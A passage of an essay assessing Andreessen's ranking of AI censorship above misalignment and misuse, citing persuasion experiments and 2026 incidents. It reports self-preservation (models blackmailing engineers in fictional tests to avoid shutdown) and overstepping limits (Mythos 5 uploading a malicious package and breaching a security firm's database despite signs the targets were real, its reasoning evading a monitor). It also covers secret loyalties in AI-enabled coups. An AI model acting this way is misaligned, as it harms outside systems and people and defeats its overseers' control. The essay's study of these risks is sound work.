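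Larger experiments tested chatbots that were openly trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and giving it instructions on how to persuade did so by up to 27 per cent. Using larger models and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

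The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This gives some support to the fear of an AI "programmed to lie", though for a different reason from the one Andreessen borrowed from Musk. A developer who wanted only a more persuasive model might make it less truthful without intending to.

Lin and colleagues (Nature, 2025) tested how well chatbots could persuade voters during real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. These effects are large compared with those of political advertising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now also beat skilled human persuaders.

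Biased AI can also influence people's opinions through writing suggestions. In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that quietly suggested text favouring one answer. The suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. An assistant built into email or a word processor could have this effect on people who would never ask a chatbot for political advice.

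These experiments probably overstate the effect of one ordinary conversation. Researchers usually pay participants, who therefore read messages they might otherwise skip, and no rival campaign responds to the chatbot during the session. The experiments usually measure reported attitudes rather than votes. Most commercial chatbots also lean much less than the ones researchers instruct to persuade. But a single session can't show what years of daily use would do. Small effects might accumulate, or users might learn to discount a source they recognise as slanted, and none of these experiments shows which.

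### How close AI is to a single layer

Americans do not yet use AI as their main guide to politics. Hall and his colleagues estimated in late 2025 that one in five had asked ChatGPT about politics. A March 2026 survey cited by Schaul found that nearly half of Americans use AI for news at least occasionally, but few use it directly to understand politics. Westwood, whose laboratory ran the survey, says people of both parties are keeping AI "at arm's length from their votes".

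Andreessen's factor of a thousand depends mostly on AI's control over access, which has only begun. The clearest case is in Utah, where the state lets AI systems make some medical decisions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a Nolla Health system that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It chooses from a short list of creams and other topical drugs. A physician must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. Another company's AI already renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

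These systems do decide whether a patient gets a medicine, as Andreessen predicted. But the state sets the limits, the tasks are narrow, and patients the AI turns down can still see a doctor. For AI to become a control layer in his sense, seeing a doctor instead would have to become impossible, or too slow and expensive for most people. There is also no sign that the prescribing depends on anyone's politics.

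No single company controls the underlying models either. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Andreessen counted six or more companies getting "remarkably similar results", although OpenAI had seemed far ahead at the end of 2022. He said that once one company had shown that such a model was possible, five more could follow within a year. But he added that only the giant cloud-computing firms and foreign governments' investment funds could supply the billions of dollars needed to expand such a company. Rivals that depend on the same few backers may be less independent than they look.

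### An illustrative election

An example with invented numbers shows how much competition between chatbots could matter. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, 40 per cent of them consult the same chatbot, and it changes the votes of 2 in every 100 users, all in one direction. That is 4,000,000 × 0.02 = 80,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close election.

Suppose instead that the same 4 million people use several chatbots. Half use chatbots that push towards party A, 30 per cent use chatbots that push towards party B, and 20 per cent use neutral ones. If each slanted chatbot is equally persuasive, A gains 40,000 votes and B gains 24,000. A's net gain is 16,000, a fifth of the gain from the single chatbot. Competition cancels out most of the effect on the result, but 64,000 people have still changed their vote and no chatbot's answers have become fairer.

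They cancel out only because the chatbots push in different directions. If every company's chatbot leaned towards A, the total would be 80,000 again, however many companies there were. The measurements support Andreessen most on this point. American models come from competing companies but mostly lean the same way, so having six suppliers protects voters less than it would if the models leaned in different directions. Still, the lean varies a good deal, and Gemini is close to neutral in several tests. Users in Hall's research also preferred unslanted answers whatever their party, which gives companies a commercial reason to reduce the slant.

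If the law requires every chatbot to favour A, neither the split between companies nor users' preferences can provide that protection. The four Chinese models Pan and Xu tested came from competing developers, yet all refused political questions more often than the American ones. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, which made it harder for users to turn to a foreign competitor.

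## Whether censorship outweighs misalignment and misuse

Ranking one danger above another requires estimates of how likely each is, how much harm it would do and whether that harm would be reversible. Andreessen's factor of a thousand includes none of these estimates for a catastrophe.

The ranking depends heavily on the missing estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that political control of AI has a 50 per cent chance of happening and an AI catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance. If expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, political control ranks higher only if the catastrophe would be less than 50 times as bad. Few people would say that an event that killed most of humanity would be less than 50 times as bad as political control. But if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the multiple rises to 500,000 and the ranking is much easier to defend. Andreessen's claim therefore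 depends on the probability of catastrophe being close to zero.

At first sight, reversibility also counts against his ranking. Extinction would be permanent, whereas by his own account American social media censorship lasted about a decade before a few people loosened it.

### The "category error" argument

Andreessen puts the probability so low because he thinks killer AI is a "category error", the mistake of giving a thing a property that its kind cannot have. In the a16z essay he argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to do so. He says AI did not evolve this way and is code that people build, own and control. He thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and that because it isn't alive, it has no goals or wants.

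This is a good argument against the film version, in which a machine wakes up and starts to hate people, but an AI can do harm without being alive or hating anyone. Harm requires only that a capable system keeps choosing actions that bring about some result, and that the result or the means are bad for people. A chess program isn't alive, yet it picks moves that lead to checkmate and changes its plan when the opponent blocks it. Safety researchers often illustrate the danger with an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and, without any ill will, uses up everything people need in the process.

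Andreessen discussed the example on a podcast, Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, while answering critics of his 2023 essay. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder by a start-up investor, appeared a week after the essay and agreed entirely with its account of AI's benefits, but not with what followed. The writer Sam Harris disputed the "category error" claim with Andreessen in person, according to Summify's *Debating the Future of AI*, a summary of their conversation. In response to the 2024 podcasts, Altman and Buchanan answered his account of the White House meetings, and Masnick attacked his reasons for backing Trump. None of these replies addresses the factor of a thousand.

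Andreessen also calls the fear of AI catastrophe unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Those are fair questions. Researchers can't run an experiment on extinction, but they can test whether AI systems sometimes carry out a task by harmful means that nobody asked for, even when the systems have evidence that the harm is real. The claim that more capable systems would do this on a catastrophic scale and Andreessen's own claim about the control layer are both forecasts, and no experiment available today could falsify either one.

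### What AI models did in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

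Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely took such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the behaviour misaligned. It concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

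Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos had been more sceptical. His *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats the incidents disclosed in July mainly as failures of containment, like an earlier case in which OpenAI's test agent got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But poor containment explains how the models reached the outside world, not why Mythos 5 attacked what it found there.

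The incidents count heavily against the "category error" argument. Mythos 5 pursued a target past one obstacle after another, in a way its developer had not intended, even though it isn't alive and perhaps wants nothing in any human sense. The researchers also partly met Andreessen's demand for a test by changing the evidence shown to the model and measuring what it did.

These incidents don't come close to showing that AI will cause extinction. Anthropic found that the models didn't pursue anything beyond the exercise, coordinate with other AI agents or try to hide what they had done. One model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, although it continued in most reruns. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security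 efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, not covered by these findings, in which the UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Later models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Andreessen could reasonably say that this is how engineers fix any faulty machine, but they have to detect a fault to fix it before it does great harm. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

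*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies, placed in fictional scenarios, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, and said that its later models never did it. On his firm's podcast in May 2026, Andreessen blamed "doomers", his word for people who expect AI to end in disaster. According to a summary, *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), his advice was "don't build the killer AI" and don't train it on text that says it should be one.

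Safety researchers are not the only people who have written about evil machines, and Andreessen's own essay traces the fear through *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. More importantly, if his explanation is right, a model can pick up harmful behaviour from its training data without its developers intending it, which is misalignment. The Next Web (2026) suggests that the model was only completing a familiar pattern and had no real goals. That may be true, but blackmail would harm an engineer just as much either way.

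The blackmail tests give Andreessen some grounds for suspicion. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the tests were meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The break-ins are better evidence, because nobody intended them.

### Misuse, and his answer to it

Andreessen accepts that misuse is a danger but trusts criminal law and AI-based defence to contain it, because nearly everything that criminals, terrorists or hostile governments might do with AI is already illegal. He thinks trying to stop the spread of AI would take so much oppression that no society would be left to protect.

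Criminal law works reasonably well against fraud, where a bank can refund the victim and a court can punish the thief, but much less well when the damage is permanent. Andreessen points out that making a bioweapon is already illegal, but convicting the maker would not stop an epidemic. The threat of prison also does little to deter someone willing to die, or hackers whose own government protects them.

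Andreessen puts prevention before prosecution, so his answer relies mostly on defence. This is a strong idea in software, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it offered Mythos first to just over 40 organisations to give defenders a head start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But defenders had that head start only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. If AI is "like air", as Andreessen puts it, attackers and defenders get each new model on the same day. Axios also notes that no regulator required the delay and that other companies might not choose it.

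After a flaw is found, somebody also has to write and test a repair, and everyone who uses the software has to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated. Suppose AI finds 1,000 serious flaws a month in widely used programs and their maintainers can repair 600. After a year, 4,800 known flaws would still be open. AI can speed up the writing of repairs too, so the backlog need not last, but defence works only if flaws are repaired as fast as they are found.

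Biological defence is harder still, because nobody can send a fix to people already infected. Andreessen includes it in his plan, and AI may well help produce vaccines faster, but a fast-spreading disease could still kill a great many people before a vaccine reached them.

AI developers provide some protection against misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company's threat-intelligence team identified and disrupted hackers who were using its model. The team could do this because the hackers were using a service that Anthropic ran. A developer cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded to their own computers.

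### Whose values, and whether the system obeys anyone

On alignment, Andreessen asks who should decide which values a model follows, while safety researchers mostly ask whether an AI system will reliably do what anyone intends.

The Mythos 5 incident raises only the researchers' question, because neither progressives nor conservatives wanted the model to break into a security company, and replacing Anthropic's staff with people of different politics would not have prevented it. Andreessen's question is the only one that applies to Chinese chatbots that refuse to discuss their government's critics, because the problem is what their developers intend, and the chatbots are probably doing it.

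Progress on alignment can make Andreessen's concern about political control more urgent. A censor needs a model that reliably follows instructions, and xAI's trouble with Grok shows how badly a crude instruction can go wrong. With better alignment techniques, an owner could give a model a subtle, consistent political slant. Andreessen's supporters could fairly criticize safety research for this, since it tends to treat control by the developer as the solution.

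But Andreessen's main premise, that AI will become a control layer over much of life, also supports his critics. If patients go through AI to reach hospitals, and borrowers to reach banks, a model that explains away evidence of harm will do far more damage than it could in a security test. It might cut off thousands of people's benefits with no political motive. The control layer would therefore raise the stakes of unreliable AI as well as those of censorship.

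His reasons for doubting the pessimists also apply to his own warning. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued in April 2026 that both utopians and doomers expect change too quickly, given the messy reality of eight billion people. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called Yann LeCun the most credible critic of large language models, which LeCun considers an evolutionary dead end. If society adopts AI slowly, or the technology stalls, both catastrophe and the control layer become less likely in the near future.

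### The case against the remedies

Andreessen's argument is stronger on the proposed remedies than on the risks. Safeguards against misuse limit what a model will produce, and a company that has built a filter for hacking could build one for politics. In his slippery-slope argument, he predicts that somebody will ask it to. But a filter can be fairly narrow, and outsiders can check whether it also blocks political questions. Anthropic found that its cybersecurity filters would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth, but it turns them off for tests like these because they flag so much legitimate security work. Even a filter with no political purpose can therefore get in the way of honest users.

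He also expects regulation to leave a few large companies in charge. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers supported to break up banks that were "too big to fail". He says big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. A handful of licensed AI companies would depend on the government's goodwill, and the unclear approval process of June 2026 suggests how officials could use that dependence.

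Warnings about danger can also serve the companies that issue them, as people outside Andreessen's camp point out. Masnick, one of Andreessen's harshest critics, describes an open letter that the chipmaker Nvidia organised in July 2026 to defend open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed late. Anthropic, which has never released such a model, did not sign, and Masnick accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport calls the companies' habit of publicising frightening futures while building towards them "doom trolling". Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became prominent in 2023 and 2024 and used language reminiscent of religion. This is a milder version of Andreessen's charge that the movement is a cult, though Amodei adds that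 many others had thought soberly about the risks for years.

Anthropic uses its September assessment to argue for slowing frontier AI development, which would also restrict its competitors. That is a reason to scrutinize the policy, but a much weaker reason to doubt the break-ins, because they embarrassed the company and it has agreed to let METR, an outside evaluation group, investigate them.

The lawyer Preston Byrne, who represents clients in disputes with internet regulators around the world, turns these suspicions into a legal argument in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026). Byrne is responding to an essay in which Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's and agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with regulation for companies that refuse. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.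 Byrne replies that nobody has a constitutional right to commit accounting fraud, whereas American law generally protects writing software as expression unless the author means to commit or assist a crime. Byrne also sees a competition-law problem in coordination between Anthropic and OpenAI, the market's largest companies.

Byrne expects the evaluators to become censors. Byrne's precedent is the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising-industry body that wrote voluntary safety standards for online platforms. Byrne reports that the House Judiciary Committee said the alliance used its members' collective power to influence what Twitter removed.

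The legal argument is strong against a rule that dictates a model's answers or forbids people to publish code. It is much weaker against rules on what AI systems do, since breaking into a database isn't speech merely because software did it. Rules that let evaluators inspect a model before release fall in between. Byrne's precedent is a good reason to define evaluators' powers narrowly and keep them away from political content, but it doesn't rule out checking whether a model will attack outside systems. Byrne is also right that nobody has evidence that AI will destroy humanity, but the case for testing doesn't depend on the risk of extinction.

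### Seizure of power as a catastrophe

Some researchers who worry about AI catastrophe share much of Andreessen's fear. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems that obeyed one leader could replace those soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns of "secret loyalties", which someone could build into a model so that it served that person while appearing to serve everyone. Such a model would be close to the AI "programmed to lie" that Andreessen describes.

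With this argument, his side can better answer the objection that political control is reversible. Censorship on social media depended on staff who could leak or resign, and on owners who could change their minds. A government that could run its police, courts and army with obedient AI might not depend on such people, and its rule might last indefinitely. Political control would then be a catastrophic risk, as serious as misalignment and misuse but not more serious, and the danger would be the same whichever party the leader belonged to.

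### Measures that serve both aims

Some precautions help against both censorship and catastrophe. An outside auditor who looks for hidden aims in a model can also look for hidden political loyalties. Companies can publish their system prompts and report serious incidents. Testers can properly isolate models from the internet without limiting anyone's speech. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR access to records and lets employees share confidential information with it. Similar access could help an investigator find out whether anyone had ordered a political slant.

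Open-weight models are probably the best protection against censorship, since others can host them out of a censor's reach, as Amazon did with DeepSeek. But a developer cannot withdraw a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous, or stop its users from removing the safeguards. The case for openness is strong for a model that mainly writes essays and answers questions, but a delay is easier to justify if the model can break into every major operating system and defenders need time to fix the flaws. Published criteria and a fixed time limit for the delay would leave officials less room to trade approval for political favours, though someone would still have the power to hold the model back.
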